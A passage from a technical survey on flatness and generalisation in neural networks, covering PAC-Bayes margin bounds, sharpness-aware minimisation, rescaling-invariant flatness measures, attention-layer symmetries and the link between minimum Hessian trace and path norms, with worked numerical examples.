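To prove this, we discard the noise that changes some score by γ/4 or more. At least half of the probability remains, so the divergence at most roughly doubles. The remaining noise changes the difference between two scores by less than γ/2. If the trained network misclassifies an input, its margin there is at most zero, so every noisy network has a margin below γ/2. If a noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, the trained network's margin there is below γ. We therefore apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to the noisy networks, counting every margin of at most γ/2 as a mistake, and this gives a bound for the trained network.

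It remains to find out how much noise the margin allows. Let $U_i$ be the noise in layer i, and let inputs have Euclidean length at most B. If the spectral norm of $U_i$ is at most 1/d of that of $W_i$ in each of the d layers, then

$$\|f_{w+\nu}(x)-f_w(x)\|_2\ \le\ eB\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_\sigma\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|_\sigma}{\|W_i\|_\sigma}$$

The proof bounds the error layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most $\|W_i\|_\sigma+\|U_i\|_\sigma$ and adds a new error of at most $\|U_i\|_\sigma$ times the length of its input. Across all layers, the $\|U_i\|_\sigma$ terms in the multipliers increase the error by a factor of at most $(1+1/d)^d$, which is less than $e$.

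Neyshabur and colleagues then assemble the bound as follows:

1. Rescale whole layers so that they all have the same spectral norm β. This leaves the function and the final bound unchanged.
2. Use Gaussian noise with standard deviation s for every weight. In layers of at most h units, its spectral norm is at most $s\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$ in all layers at once, with probability at least one half.
3. Choose the largest s for which the scores change by at most γ/4, and insert it into the divergence $\|w\|_2^2/(2s^2)$.
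4. The right s depends on β, which depends on the data. Repeat the argument for a fixed grid of about $dm^{1/(2d)}$ values of β, and use the nearest one. Ten layers and 50,000 examples need only about 17 values.

The result is

$$L_0(w)\ \le\ \hat L_\gamma(w)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2d^2h\ln(dh)\prod_i\|W_i\|_\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{dm}{\delta}}{\gamma^2m}}\right)$$

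where $\|W_i\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. Because of the first step, rescaling whole layers does not change this bound, but rescaling single units can.

The bound now replaces the measured sharpness with a worst-case limit on the change in the scores, so a network that is flatter than this limit gets no better guarantee. The replacement also makes the bound much larger. For ten layers of 1,000 units with spectral norms of 1, inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, the proof allows s to be only about 0.00002. With $\|w\|_2^2 = 1{,}000$ and 50,000 examples, as before, the second term is then about 17,000.

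Even with the most favourable product of spectral norms, the bound improves on parameter counting only if $\|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|_\sigma^2$ is well below h/d, which is 100 in this example. This requires a layer's weights to act mostly in a few directions, unlike those of a random matrix. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of Bartlett and colleagues' spectral bound, from the previous section, is always at least as good. They contribute a simpler proof that leaves the choice of noise open.

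Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) revisit that choice in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*. They object to using the same noise for every weight and to the loose estimate of the noise's spectral norm. For a layer of 1,000 units, the estimate above is about 146s, while the spectral norm of such a random matrix is typically close to 63s. They use a matrix that describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, and derive the noise that minimises the divergence while keeping the scores within the margin. Their approach recovers several earlier bounds as special cases and tightens some of them.

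### Bounding sharpness without an exponential in depth

The product of spectral norms can grow exponentially with depth. Neyshabur and colleagues, in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, show that expected sharpness need not, if the network meets three conditions. For a given input, let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in layer i and a 0 for each inactive one, so that the network acts as the product of the matrices $D_iW_i$. The conditions are:

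- **No cancellation between layers.** If we cut any run of consecutive layers in two after layer c, the Frobenius norm of the whole product is at least $\mu/\sqrt{h_c}$ times the product of the norms of the two parts, where $h_c$ is the width at the cut.
- **Few units near their threshold.** In every layer, the share of units that receive a sum within t of zero is at most $C_2t$, so small noise switches few units on or off.
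- **No unit with unusually large weights.** The squared length of any unit's incoming weights is at most $C_3^2$ times the average over the layer, counting only active units in the total. Otherwise, switching on one unit could change the output a lot.

The first condition controls the effect of noise while the active units stay the same. Replacing the weights of layer i by noise of level $s_i$ gives an output whose expected size, relative to the original output, is at most

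$$r_i = \frac{s_i\sqrt{h_ih_{i-1}}}{\mu^2\|D_iW_i\|_F}$$

Expanding the noisy network into all combinations of original and noisy layers shows that the total relative change is at most $\prod_i(1+r_i)-1$. If every $r_i$ is $r/d$, this is at most $e^r-1$ at any depth, or about 0.105 for $r = 0.1$. The other two conditions give a similar limit on the effect of units that switch.

To keep $r_i$ at r/d, however, we must reduce the noise in each layer, which raises the divergence. Up to constants and logarithms, the last term of the PAC-Bayes bound becomes

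$$\frac{d}{\mu^2 r}\sqrt{\frac Nm}$$

where N is the number of weights. The exponential in depth has gone, but the weight norms have cancelled and the parameter count has returned.

Neyshabur and colleagues checked the conditions numerically on a network with ten layers of 1,000 units, trained on MNIST. μ was at least 1/4, $C_2$ at most 5 and $C_3$ at most 3. With about ten million weights and 60,000 examples, these values make the last term about 2,000/r, so the theorem gives no useful bound for this network even though it satisfies the conditions. All three values were very similar before training, when the weights were random. The conditions may therefore explain why sharpness does not explode with depth, but they cannot explain why one trained network generalises better than another.

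### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The PAC-Bayes bound also inspired a successful training method. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proved that with high probability

$$L(w)\ \le\ \max_{\|\nu\|_2\le\rho}\hat L(w+\nu)+\sqrt{\frac{N\ln\!\big(1+\tfrac{\|w\|_2^2}{\rho^2}(1+\sqrt{\ln(m)/N})^2\big)+4\ln(m/\delta)+\dots}{m-1}}$$

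where the dots stand for further logarithmic terms. The proof starts from the Gaussian bound with a wider prior, which puts the norm inside a logarithm. Since Gaussian noise of a suitable level has length at most ρ with high probability, the average training loss under noise is at most the worst loss within that distance, plus a small correction. To put the trained network on the left-hand side, Foret and colleagues assume that noise does not lower the test loss on average. They expect this to hold at the end of training, but not for all weights.

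Their method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), replaces the square root with an ordinary weight penalty, $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$, and minimises the sum of this penalty and the first term. Each update takes a step of length ρ in the direction in which the loss on the current batch rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. For a wide ResNet with basic image augmentation, SAM lowered the test error from 3.5 to 2.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8 to 16.5 per cent on CIFAR-100. SAM needs two gradients per update, so Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for twice as many epochs.

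The theorem does not guarantee these improvements. With ten million weights, 50,000 examples, $\|w\|_2^2 = 1{,}000$ and ρ = 0.05, the square root is about 51, so the bound is vacuous. For the same N, m and ρ, it remains vacuous unless $\|w\|_2^2$ is below about 0.00005. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) proves a bound with the largest Hessian eigenvalue in place of the worst loss, but this bound relies on the same assumption about noise and also has the parameter count inside the square root.

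This vacuous bound also fails to rank training methods correctly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) point out in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that the PAC-Bayes argument concerns random noise, and that replacing this noise with the worst perturbation only loosens the bound. They compared three ways of perturbing the weights during training. Random noise and the worst perturbation for the whole training set hardly improved the test error. Only finding a separate worst perturbation for each group of 128 examples improved it substantially. Yet the bound is loosest for this last method, because separate worst perturbations raise the average loss at least as much as a single shared one.

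SAM's success also provides only weak evidence that flatness itself lowers test error. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured sharpness over groups of 128 examples and found that SAM with batches of 1,024 reached flatter minima than ordinary training with batches of 128. But SAM had a higher test error, 6.80% versus 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% versus 25.06% on CIFAR-100.

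## Which measures of flatness are unchanged by rescaling?

Rescaling a ReLU network leaves several measures of flatness unchanged. Some are unchanged only if the rescaling uses one factor per layer, while others also allow a separate factor for every unit. Theorems about the generalisation gap exist for only a few of these measures.

Two small networks are enough to compare them. The first is the one-unit network v max(0, ux) with the loss (uv − 1)²/2, at the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The second adds up two such units:

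$$f(x) = v_1\max(0, u_1x_1) + v_2\max(0, u_2x_2)$$

The network has two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the two. All four weights start at 1. Multiplying u₁ by 10 and dividing v₁ by 10 rescales one unit and leaves the other unchanged, which scaling a whole layer by a common factor cannot do. Rescaling the one unit raises the Hessian trace from 2 to about 51.

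### The smallest trace over all rescalings

Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, take the smallest Hessian trace that rescaling whole layers can achieve. Let $T_i$ be the sum of the second derivatives for layer i. Multiplying that layer by $\alpha_i$ divides $T_i$ by $\alpha_i^2$, so the task is to minimise $\sum_i T_i/\alpha_i^2$ over factors whose product is 1. A sum of d positive numbers is at least d times their geometric mean, and here the geometric mean does not depend on the factors because they cancel. For a network of d layers without biases, the minimum is therefore

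$$\mathrm{MS}(w) = d\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d T_i\Big)^{1/d}$$

In the one-unit network this gives 2 at both points. Networks with biases have no such simple formula, because each layer's bias is also multiplied by the factors of all the layers before it.

The measure is quick to compute. While the same units stay active, each output score is linear in any single weight, so its second derivative with respect to that weight is zero. For the cross-entropy loss, the trace then depends only on first derivatives, and K + 1 backward passes are enough to compute it for K classes. On 1,000 examples, Ibayashi and colleagues computed it in 0.021 seconds for a fully connected network, compared with 12.23 seconds by direct differentiation.

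Rescaling a single unit does change minimum sharpness. In the two-unit network, both layers start with a trace of 1. After the first unit is rescaled, the traces are 0.505 and 50.5, and minimum sharpness rises from 2 to 10.1. Vardhan and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising over a rescaling factor for every unit. Ibayashi and colleagues support minimum sharpness with a correlation on MNIST with partly random labels, not with a theorem about test error.

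Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) had also obtained an invariant measure from a minimisation, which they called normalised flat minima, but they started from a PAC-Bayes bound. A simplified version shows why this works. Give each weight $w_i$ its own noise level $s_i$, and let $h_i$ be the second derivative for that weight. Expected sharpness plus divergence is then about

$$\sum_i \Big(\frac{h_i s_i^2}{2} + \frac{w_i^2}{2s_i^2}\Big)$$

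and the best noise levels reduce this to $\sum_i |w_i|\sqrt{h_i}$. Rescaling multiplies $|w_i|$ by some factor and divides $\sqrt{h_i}$ by the same factor, so the sum stays the same, even if we rescale one unit at a time. But the best noise levels depend on the trained weights, as they did for noise proportional to the weights, so a valid bound has to pay extra for choosing them. Ibayashi and colleagues also found the original method for estimating the second derivatives slow and numerically unstable.

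### Perturbations in proportion to the weights

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes the set of allowed perturbations. da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, write it as the average over batches of

$$\max_{\|\nu/|w|\|_2\le\rho}\ \hat L(w+\nu)-\hat L(w)$$

where the division is entry by entry, so ρ limits the relative change in the weights. If rescaling makes a weight ten times as large, the weight may also move ten times as far. Every perturbation of the original network then has a counterpart that gives the same function, so the maximum is the same. This holds for single units as well as whole layers.

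For ρ = 0.1 in the one-unit network, the worst perturbation raises both weights by about 7 per cent and the loss by 0.0107, at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Within an ordinary ball of radius 0.1, the worst perturbation raises the loss by 0.0107 at (1, 1) but by about 0.5 at (10, 0.1).

Estimating adaptive sharpness requires only gradients, but gradient steps may miss the true maximum. The measure also has the drawbacks of proportional perturbations described earlier, because zero weights stay at zero and the divergence in the obvious PAC-Bayes bound grows with the number of non-zero weights.

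### Curvature multiplied by weight size

Rescaling a layer by α divides its second derivatives by α² and multiplies its squared norm by α², so the product of the two is invariant. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* uses this product for each layer:

$$\|W_i\|_F^2\ \mathrm{Tr}(H_i)$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian with respect to that layer's weights. A second version uses the largest eigenvalue in place of the trace. Neither survives the rescaling of single units, so the paper adds the quantity $w_j^\top H_j w_j$ for each unit, where $w_j$ holds the unit's incoming weights and $H_j$ their second derivatives. This is invariant under every rescaling, but it measures the curvature in only one direction, the one that enlarges all the unit's incoming weights by the same percentage.

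Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, refined the layer version and proved a bound for it. They split the network at one layer, f(x) = g(Wφ(x)), where φ(x) is the vector of q features that the earlier layers compute, W is the layer's weight matrix and g is the rest of the network. Relative flatness is

$$\kappa(W) = \sum_{s,s'} (w_s\cdot w_{s'})\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

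where $w_s$ is row s of W and $H_{s,s'}$ holds the second derivatives that involve one weight from row s and one from row s′. Despite the name, a low value means a flat minimum.

The formula comes from an identity that links features to weights. For any matrix A,

$$W(\varphi + A\varphi) = (W + WA)\,\varphi$$

so changing the features by Aφ has the same effect as changing the weights by WA. Suppose A is t times a random rotation. A rotation keeps the angles between the rows of W but points them in random directions, so on average every direction counts equally and only the traces of the blocks $H_{s,s'}$ remain. At a minimum, the average rise in training loss is $t^2\kappa(W)/(2q)$, up to terms of order t³.

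To get from here to the generalisation gap, Petzka and colleagues surround each training example with a small cloud of points in feature space. They write the gap as the sum of two terms. The first is the difference between the expected loss on new data and the average loss over the clouds, which is small if the training examples are representative. The second is the difference between the average loss over the clouds and the training loss. If the correct label is constant within each cloud, relative flatness gives the second term. Standard results on estimating a density from a sample bound the first. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring smaller terms,

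$$\text{generalisation gap}\ \lesssim\ m^{-\frac{2}{4+q}}\Big(\frac{\kappa(W)}{2q} + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt\delta}\Big)$$

where m is the number of training examples and the constants depend on the distribution of the features and the largest possible loss. The theorem assumes that:

- the features determine the label, so there is no label noise and inputs with the same features have the same label;
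- the label is approximately constant close to each training example in feature space;
- the features have a smooth probability density;
- the weights are at a local minimum, and the network is twice differentiable.

The assumption about labels matters. When Petzka and colleagues moved the two classes in synthetic data closer together, so that labels changed within short distances, relative flatness no longer correlated with the gap. The assumption about density is a bigger problem for ReLU networks. A ReLU unit usually outputs exactly zero for a sizeable share of inputs, and a distribution that puts so much probability on one value has no density, so the theorem does not strictly cover such features.

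The bound also shrinks very slowly. With 100 features and 50,000 examples, the factor in front is 0.81, and halving it takes 2⁵² times as much data. Petzka and colleagues attribute this to the bound covering every smooth distribution at once, and expect it to shrink faster on real data. The constants also depend on the features, and therefore on the earlier layers, so the trained network with the lower κ may have the larger bound.

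Relative flatness is invariant when we rescale whole layers or the units that W feeds into, but not when we rescale the units that supply the features. Rescaling those units raises it from 2 to 51 for the output layer of the two-unit network. We can fix this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation over the training set and multiplying the matching weights by the same number before computing κ. (The theorem uses the variance here, but only the standard deviation makes the factors cancel.) The measure still ignores the curvature in all layers but one.

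In linear regression, κ is a constant times the squared norm of the weights, which is the ridge regression penalty. The Hessian is the same at every minimum of a linear model, so relative flatness differs between these minima only if their weights have different norms.

#### Convolutional networks

Many image networks end with a convolution, an average over all positions in the image, and a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derived an exact formula for this case. Since averaging is linear, the score of class j is $k_j\cdot\bar\varphi$, where $k_j$ is the filter for that class and $\bar\varphi$ is the average of the image patches it sees. For one image with predicted probabilities $\hat y_j$, the Hessian trace is

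$$\mathrm{Tr}(H) = \|\bar\varphi\|^2\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)$$

The measure of Taleghani and colleagues weights each term of the sum by $\|k_j\|^2$ and averages over the images, without using second derivatives. With 30 inputs and 50 filters, the calculation took 0.005 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for automatic differentiation and 3.7 seconds for a common randomised estimate of the trace.

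This definition leaves out the terms of relative flatness that involve two different filters. Adding the same vector to every filter can therefore change its value, even though the scores all change equally and the probabilities stay the same. The full formula does not change, because it equals $\|\bar\varphi\|^2$ times the variance of the filters, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and a common shift does not affect a variance. One of the paper's tests uses ten identical filters, for which the full formula gives zero, but the paper reports a flatness of about 1,647. This is the trace, 6.1, times the squared norm of all the filters, 270, so it matches the older layer formula instead.

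Both formulas also give lower values when the network becomes more confident. For example, suppose the filters of two classes differ along the direction of $\bar\varphi$, and the correct class for an image scores 5 higher than the other. The full formula then gives 0.17. Doubling the filters doubles the lead and leaves every predicted class unchanged, but the value drops to 0.0045. This is not a rescaling, because the scores change, but it shows that a low value can reflect larger scores rather than fewer mistakes. Taleghani and colleagues reuse the bound of Petzka and colleagues, replacing κ with their own shortened measure.

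### Flatness in path coordinates

Rescaling leaves every path product unchanged, so using path products as coordinates also gives an invariant measure. In *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Yi, Meng and colleagues (2019) use the basis paths, an independent subset whose products determine those of all other paths. They write the training loss as a function of the vector b of basis-path values and define three measures: the trace of the Hessian with respect to b, the largest rise in loss within a ball around b, and the average rise when random noise is added to b. All three describe the curvature of the loss, whereas the path norm measures the size of the path products.

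In the one-unit network, the only path value is uv and the trace is 1 at both points. For larger networks, Yi and colleagues convert the perturbed path values back into weights, holding some of the marked weights fixed, so each evaluation takes one ordinary forward pass.

The PAC-Bayes bound from the previous section also holds with b in place of the weights. Rescaling then changes neither the expected sharpness nor the divergence, as long as the noise and the prior do not depend on the scale of the weights. The bound still applies to noisy networks, not to the trained one.

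The difficulty lies in the paths outside the basis, whose values are ratios. In the earlier example with products 2, 3 and 0.1, the dependent path had the value 2 × 3/0.1 = 60. If noise lowers the 0.1 to 0.05, that value jumps to 120. Yi and colleagues prove a limit on the rise in loss that shows how serious this can be. They assume that the inputs to every layer have length at most C, that the loss changes by at most $C_L$ when the output moves by 1, and that the radius ε is too small to switch any unit on or off. For d layers with D inputs, k outputs and h units per hidden layer, the largest rise within the ball is at most

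$$2\,C\,C_L\,D\,h^{d-1}k\,\Big(1+2^{\frac{3d+4}{2}}(d-1)\,h\,k\,\psi(b)\Big)\,\varepsilon,\qquad \psi(b)=\max_{1\le s\le d}\ \varepsilon^{s-1}\,\frac{\max_i|b_i|^{2d+1-s}}{\min_i|b_i|^{2d}}$$

The factor $Dh^{d-1}k$ is the number of paths, and ψ is at least the 2d-th power of the ratio of the largest to the smallest basis-path value. For a three-layer network with 784 inputs, 1,000 units per hidden layer and 10 outputs, the bound is more than 10²² times $C\,C_L\,\varepsilon$ even if this ratio is only 10. The theorem gives a lower upper bound for minima with balanced path values, but this does not establish Yi and colleagues' conclusion that these minima are flatter.

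Like the basis-path norm, these measures can change when we renumber the hidden units. None of the other measures so far has this weakness.

### Measures from information geometry

Liang, Poggio, Rakhlin and Stokes (2019) used the Fisher information matrix G, the metric based on changes in the network's predictions, to define the Fisher–Rao norm, whose square is $w^\top G w$. A short calculation shows why this is invariant. In a network of d layers without biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by $c^d$. The derivative of the output along the direction w is therefore d times the output. For squared error, with predictions treated as normally distributed with variance 1, this gives

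$$w^\top G w = d^2\,\mathbb E_x\big[f_w(x)^2\big]$$

The right-hand side depends only on the network's outputs, so any change that preserves the function preserves the norm, and a forward pass is enough to compute it. The table compares this norm with the other measures on the two small networks.

| Measure | One unit at (1, 1) | One unit at (10, 0.1) | Two units, all weights 1 | Two units, one rescaled |
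|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 | 2 | 51.0 |
| Minimum sharpness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Adaptive sharpness, ρ = 0.1 | 0.0107 | 0.0107 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
| Relative flatness of the output layer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 51.0 |
| Relative flatness, standardised features | needs two examples | needs two examples | 2 | 2 |
| Hessian trace in path coordinates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Fisher–Rao norm | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

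The Fisher–Rao norm has the most complete invariance in the table, yet it can be useless for predicting test error. At an interpolating minimum, the outputs on the training inputs equal the labels. The norm computed on those inputs with squared error is therefore the same for every network of the same depth that fits the data, however well it does on new examples. Invariance prevents rescaling from changing the measure, but a link to test error needs separate proof or evidence. Petzka and colleagues similarly criticise the lack of theory, and in their experiment the Fisher–Rao norm had the weakest correlation with the gap among five measures.

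Jang and colleagues (2022) proposed a sharpness measure that is also based on the Fisher matrix and invariant under rescaling, and used it as a penalty in training. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* is a more ambitious attempt that combines such a measure with a theory of training and a bound on test error. It defines sharpness as

$$S_R = \mathrm{Tr}(G^{-1}H)$$

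The proof of invariance requires G to have an inverse, but G has no inverse in a ReLU network. In the one-unit network, G equals H at both points, and their determinant is zero.

A generalised inverse, which ignores the directions in which G is zero, would restore the invariance. But with squared error, G and H on the training inputs are equal at every interpolating minimum, so the trace would give only the number of directions with non-zero curvature. For the one-unit network, it would be 1 at every point on the curve. The diagonal estimate from the paper's experiments, which adds a constant of 10⁻⁶ to G, is very close to 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but 1.5 at (1000, 0.001).

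The theory of training assumes that G is positive definite, that the training loss is zero at every local minimum, that the gradient noise there has a covariance proportional to G, and that loss barriers separate the minima. The first three assumptions cannot all hold. If the average loss is zero, so is the loss on every example, and so every example's gradient is zero. The gradient noise then has zero covariance, which cannot be proportional to a positive definite matrix. The paper also acknowledges that, in its approximation, the probability of ending up in a basin depends only on the ordinary Hessian, which rescaling can change.

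The paper's bound on the gap, for N weights and a prior with variance $\sigma_0^2$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\left(\frac{N^2/\sigma_0^2}{S_R\,\lambda_{\min}(G)}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(G)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of G. The text concludes that flatter minima generalise better, but $S_R$ is in the denominator, so the bound as printed gets smaller as sharpness rises. For a ReLU network $\lambda_{\min}(G)$ is zero and the bound is infinite. This leaves the proposal without a usable guarantee.

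### Attention layers have larger symmetry groups

The ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, so rescaling and permutation are the only linear changes to a hidden layer that commute with it. Rescaling a layer of n units uses n independent positive factors, one for each unit, as *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) sets out.

An attention layer has far more freedom. It computes a score for each pair of inputs x and x′ and turns the scores into the weights of its average. Treating the inputs as rows, the score is

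$$(xW_Q)(x'W_K)^\top = x\,W_QW_K^\top\,x'^\top$$

where the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ each have h columns. Nothing comes between the two matrices, so only their product matters. For any invertible h × h matrix A, we can replace $W_Q$ by $W_QA^{-1}$ and $W_K$ by $W_KA^\top$ without changing a single score. This gives h² free numbers, whereas rescaling h ReLU units gives h. The two matrices that produce the layer's output have the same symmetry, as do low-rank adapters, a common tool for fine-tuning large models.

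da Silva and colleagues count the redundancy for a layer with a single attention head, in which all four matrices are d × d. The layer has 4d² weights, and the two symmetries make 2d² of them redundant, which is half. Splitting the layer into heads reduces this share, because each head mixes only its own columns. With 768 dimensions and 12 heads of 64, it is about 4 per cent. In the ReLU network with two hidden layers of 4,000 units, rescaling accounts for only 0.04 per cent of the weights.

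Adaptive sharpness is not invariant under these larger changes, because A mixes columns instead of multiplying each weight by its own factor. Suppose a model's output is the product of a row g and a column h, each with two entries, and the target is 1. The pairs g = (1, 0), h = (1, 1) and g = (1, 10), h = (−9, 1) both give 1, and a suitable A turns one into the other. For small perturbations, adaptive sharpness is 181 times as large for the second pair. The second pair's output is the sum of −9 and 10, which nearly cancel, so small relative changes to the weights can change the output much more.

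The solution of da Silva and colleagues, which they call geodesic sharpness, treats all equivalent weight settings as one point. This takes three steps:

1. Choose a way of measuring lengths, a metric, that the symmetry does not change.
2. Allow only perturbations at right angles to the directions that leave the function unchanged, so that none of the allowed movement is wasted.
3. Follow the straightest possible curves under this metric, known as geodesics, instead of straight lines in weight space.

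If $\gamma_\xi$ is the geodesic that starts at w with velocity ξ, the measure is the average over batches of

$$\max_{\|\xi\|_w\le\rho}\ \hat L(\gamma_\xi(1))-\hat L(w)$$

where $\|\xi\|_w$ is the length of ξ under the metric at w. In the one-unit network, one suitable metric measures relative changes. The geodesics then multiply both weights by the same growing factor, and for ρ = 0.1 the loss rises by 0.0115 from both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Adaptive sharpness gave 0.0107. The two agree to first order, and da Silva and colleagues show that ignoring the bending of the geodesics recovers adaptive sharpness under suitable metrics. In larger networks they approximate the curves by a second-order formula and need only gradients.

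Earlier, Rangamani and colleagues (2019) also merged equivalent weight settings, but only those related by rescaling, and used the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian on the resulting space. Miyagawa's quotient flatness uses the trace on such a space. For transformers, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that the merged space is smooth outside a set of exceptional weight settings, so curvature is well defined there.

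The evidence for geodesic sharpness is correlational and comes from vision and language transformers. Its value, like that of quotient flatness, depends on the choice of metric, which da Silva and colleagues compare to choosing a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales an optimiser's steps. In the one-unit network with a target of 3 and small ρ, the loss rises nine times as much under one of their two metrics as under the other.

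## How is flatness related to the path norm?

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the smallest Hessian trace that rescaling can reach is a version of the path norm whose terms depend on the training data. In deeper ReLU networks, the path norm limits how much the output changes when the weights change, but it does not determine the trace.

### The smallest trace with one hidden layer

Take a network $f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot x)$ at an interpolating minimum, with half the squared error as the loss. The Hessian has one part that contains the squared slopes of the output and another that contains the errors. The errors are zero here, so the trace is the average squared gradient of the output:

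$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|\nabla_w f_w(x_i)\|_2^2$$

The derivative with respect to $v_j$ is the unit's output, $\phi(u_j\cdot x)$. The derivative with respect to $u_j$ is $v_jx$ if the unit is active and zero if it is not. (We assume that no example puts a unit exactly at its threshold.) Adding up the squares gives

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\sum_j\big(A_j+v_j^2B_j\big),\qquad A_j=\frac1m\sum_i\phi(u_j\cdot x_i)^2,\qquad B_j=\frac1m\sum_{i:\,u_j\cdot x_i>0}\|x_i\|_2^2$$

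Rescaling unit j by α multiplies $A_j$ by α² and divides $v_j^2$ by α². It leaves $B_j$ alone, because the same examples activate the unit. Each unit has its own factor, so we can minimise each term separately. A term is smallest when its two halves are equal, and the total is then

$$T_{\min}=2\sum_j|v_j|\sqrt{A_jB_j}$$

Vardhan and colleagues prove this formula for a wider family of activation functions. In the one-unit network with x = 1, the formula gives 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), as a rescaling-invariant measure should.

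The earlier example network, 2 max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) − max(0, 3x₁), is a better test. Suppose the training inputs are the four points (±1, ±1) and the labels are the network's own outputs. The first unit is active at (1, −1) and (−1, −1), where it outputs 3 and 1, so A₁ = 2.5 and B₁ = 1. For the second unit, A₂ = 4.5 and B₂ = 1. The trace is 2.5 + 4 + 4.5 + 1 = 12, and the best rescaling lowers it to 4√2.5 + 2√4.5, or about 10.57.

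### Uncorrelated inputs

The formula becomes simpler if the inputs are uncorrelated, each has a mean square of 1, and the data contain −x whenever they contain x. Exactly one of x and −x then activates each unit, so $A_j=\tfrac12\|u_j\|_2^2$ and $B_j=D/2$, where D is the number of inputs. This gives

$$T_{\min}=\sqrt D\,\sum_j|v_j|\,\|u_j\|_2$$

The sum on the right is a path-type norm. It multiplies the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights by the outgoing weight and adds up the results, so we can call it the grouped path norm. The four points (±1, ±1) meet the conditions exactly. The example's grouped path norm is 2√5 + 3, or about 7.47, and √2 times this is again 10.57.

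Standard Gaussian inputs meet the conditions on average, so the formula holds approximately when there are many more examples than input dimensions. Vardhan and colleagues show that it holds up to constants and logarithmic factors even with as many examples as input dimensions, if the hidden units are chosen independently of the data. But training uses the data to choose the units, and Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover one weight setting at a time.

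The grouped path norm differs from both the l1 and the l2 path norm. The table gives all three for the example, before and after doubling the second unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight.

| Quantity | Original weights | Second unit rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 12 | 24.75 |
| Smallest trace over rescalings | 10.57 | 10.57 |
| Sum of squared weights | 19 | 45.25 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights over rescalings | 14.94 | 14.94 |
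| Grouped path norm | 7.47 | 7.47 |
| l1 path norm | 9 | 9 |
| l2 path norm | 5.39 | 5.39 |

The l1 path norm is between 1 and √D times the grouped path norm. The two are equal if every unit uses a single input, and the l1 path norm is √D times as large (28 times for 784 inputs) if every unit weights all its inputs equally. With uncorrelated inputs as above, the smallest trace is therefore at least the l1 path norm. Copying hidden units shrinks the l2 path norm but leaves the grouped path norm unchanged.

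This relation depends on the ReLU. For the squared ReLU, the formula of Vardhan and colleagues contains $|v_j|^{4/3}$ instead of $|v_j|$ when the incoming weights have length 1. Replacing a unit with a thousand copies that split its outgoing weight equally would then reduce the smallest trace to a tenth of its original value.

### From a flat minimum to a small generalisation gap

With one hidden layer and suitable data, flatness alone can limit the generalisation gap. Repeating the four-step proof for the path norm with Euclidean lengths shows that the Rademacher complexity is at most $2\sqrt{D/m}$ times the grouped path norm, or $2T_{\min}/\sqrt m$ for the uncorrelated inputs above. If the smallest trace $T_{\min}$ is 10 and there are 50,000 examples, this bound is 0.09, whatever the width. The ordinary trace is at least $T_{\min}$, so a low ordinary trace also guarantees a low Rademacher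 complexity, but a high one may only reflect a bad rescaling.

Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, connect this to training. They call a minimum linearly stable if small deviations from it do not grow, on average, when stochastic gradient descent runs on a linear approximation of the network. With a learning rate of η and one example per step, a stable interpolating minimum has a Hessian trace of at most 2/η. For gradient descent on the whole training set, stability limits only the largest eigenvalue to 2/η. Wu and Su prove that, for two-layer ReLU networks of any width, a bound on either quantity limits the grouped path norm. If η = 0.01 and there are 784 uncorrelated inputs, the trace bound limits the grouped path norm to 200/√784, or about 7.

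Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, prove a similar result for a task where the inputs are D random numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. When the networks have no biases and the number of examples m is at least about D log D, the flattest interpolating networks have a grouped path norm below a constant that does not depend on D. Their Rademacher complexity is then of order √(D/m), up to logarithms.

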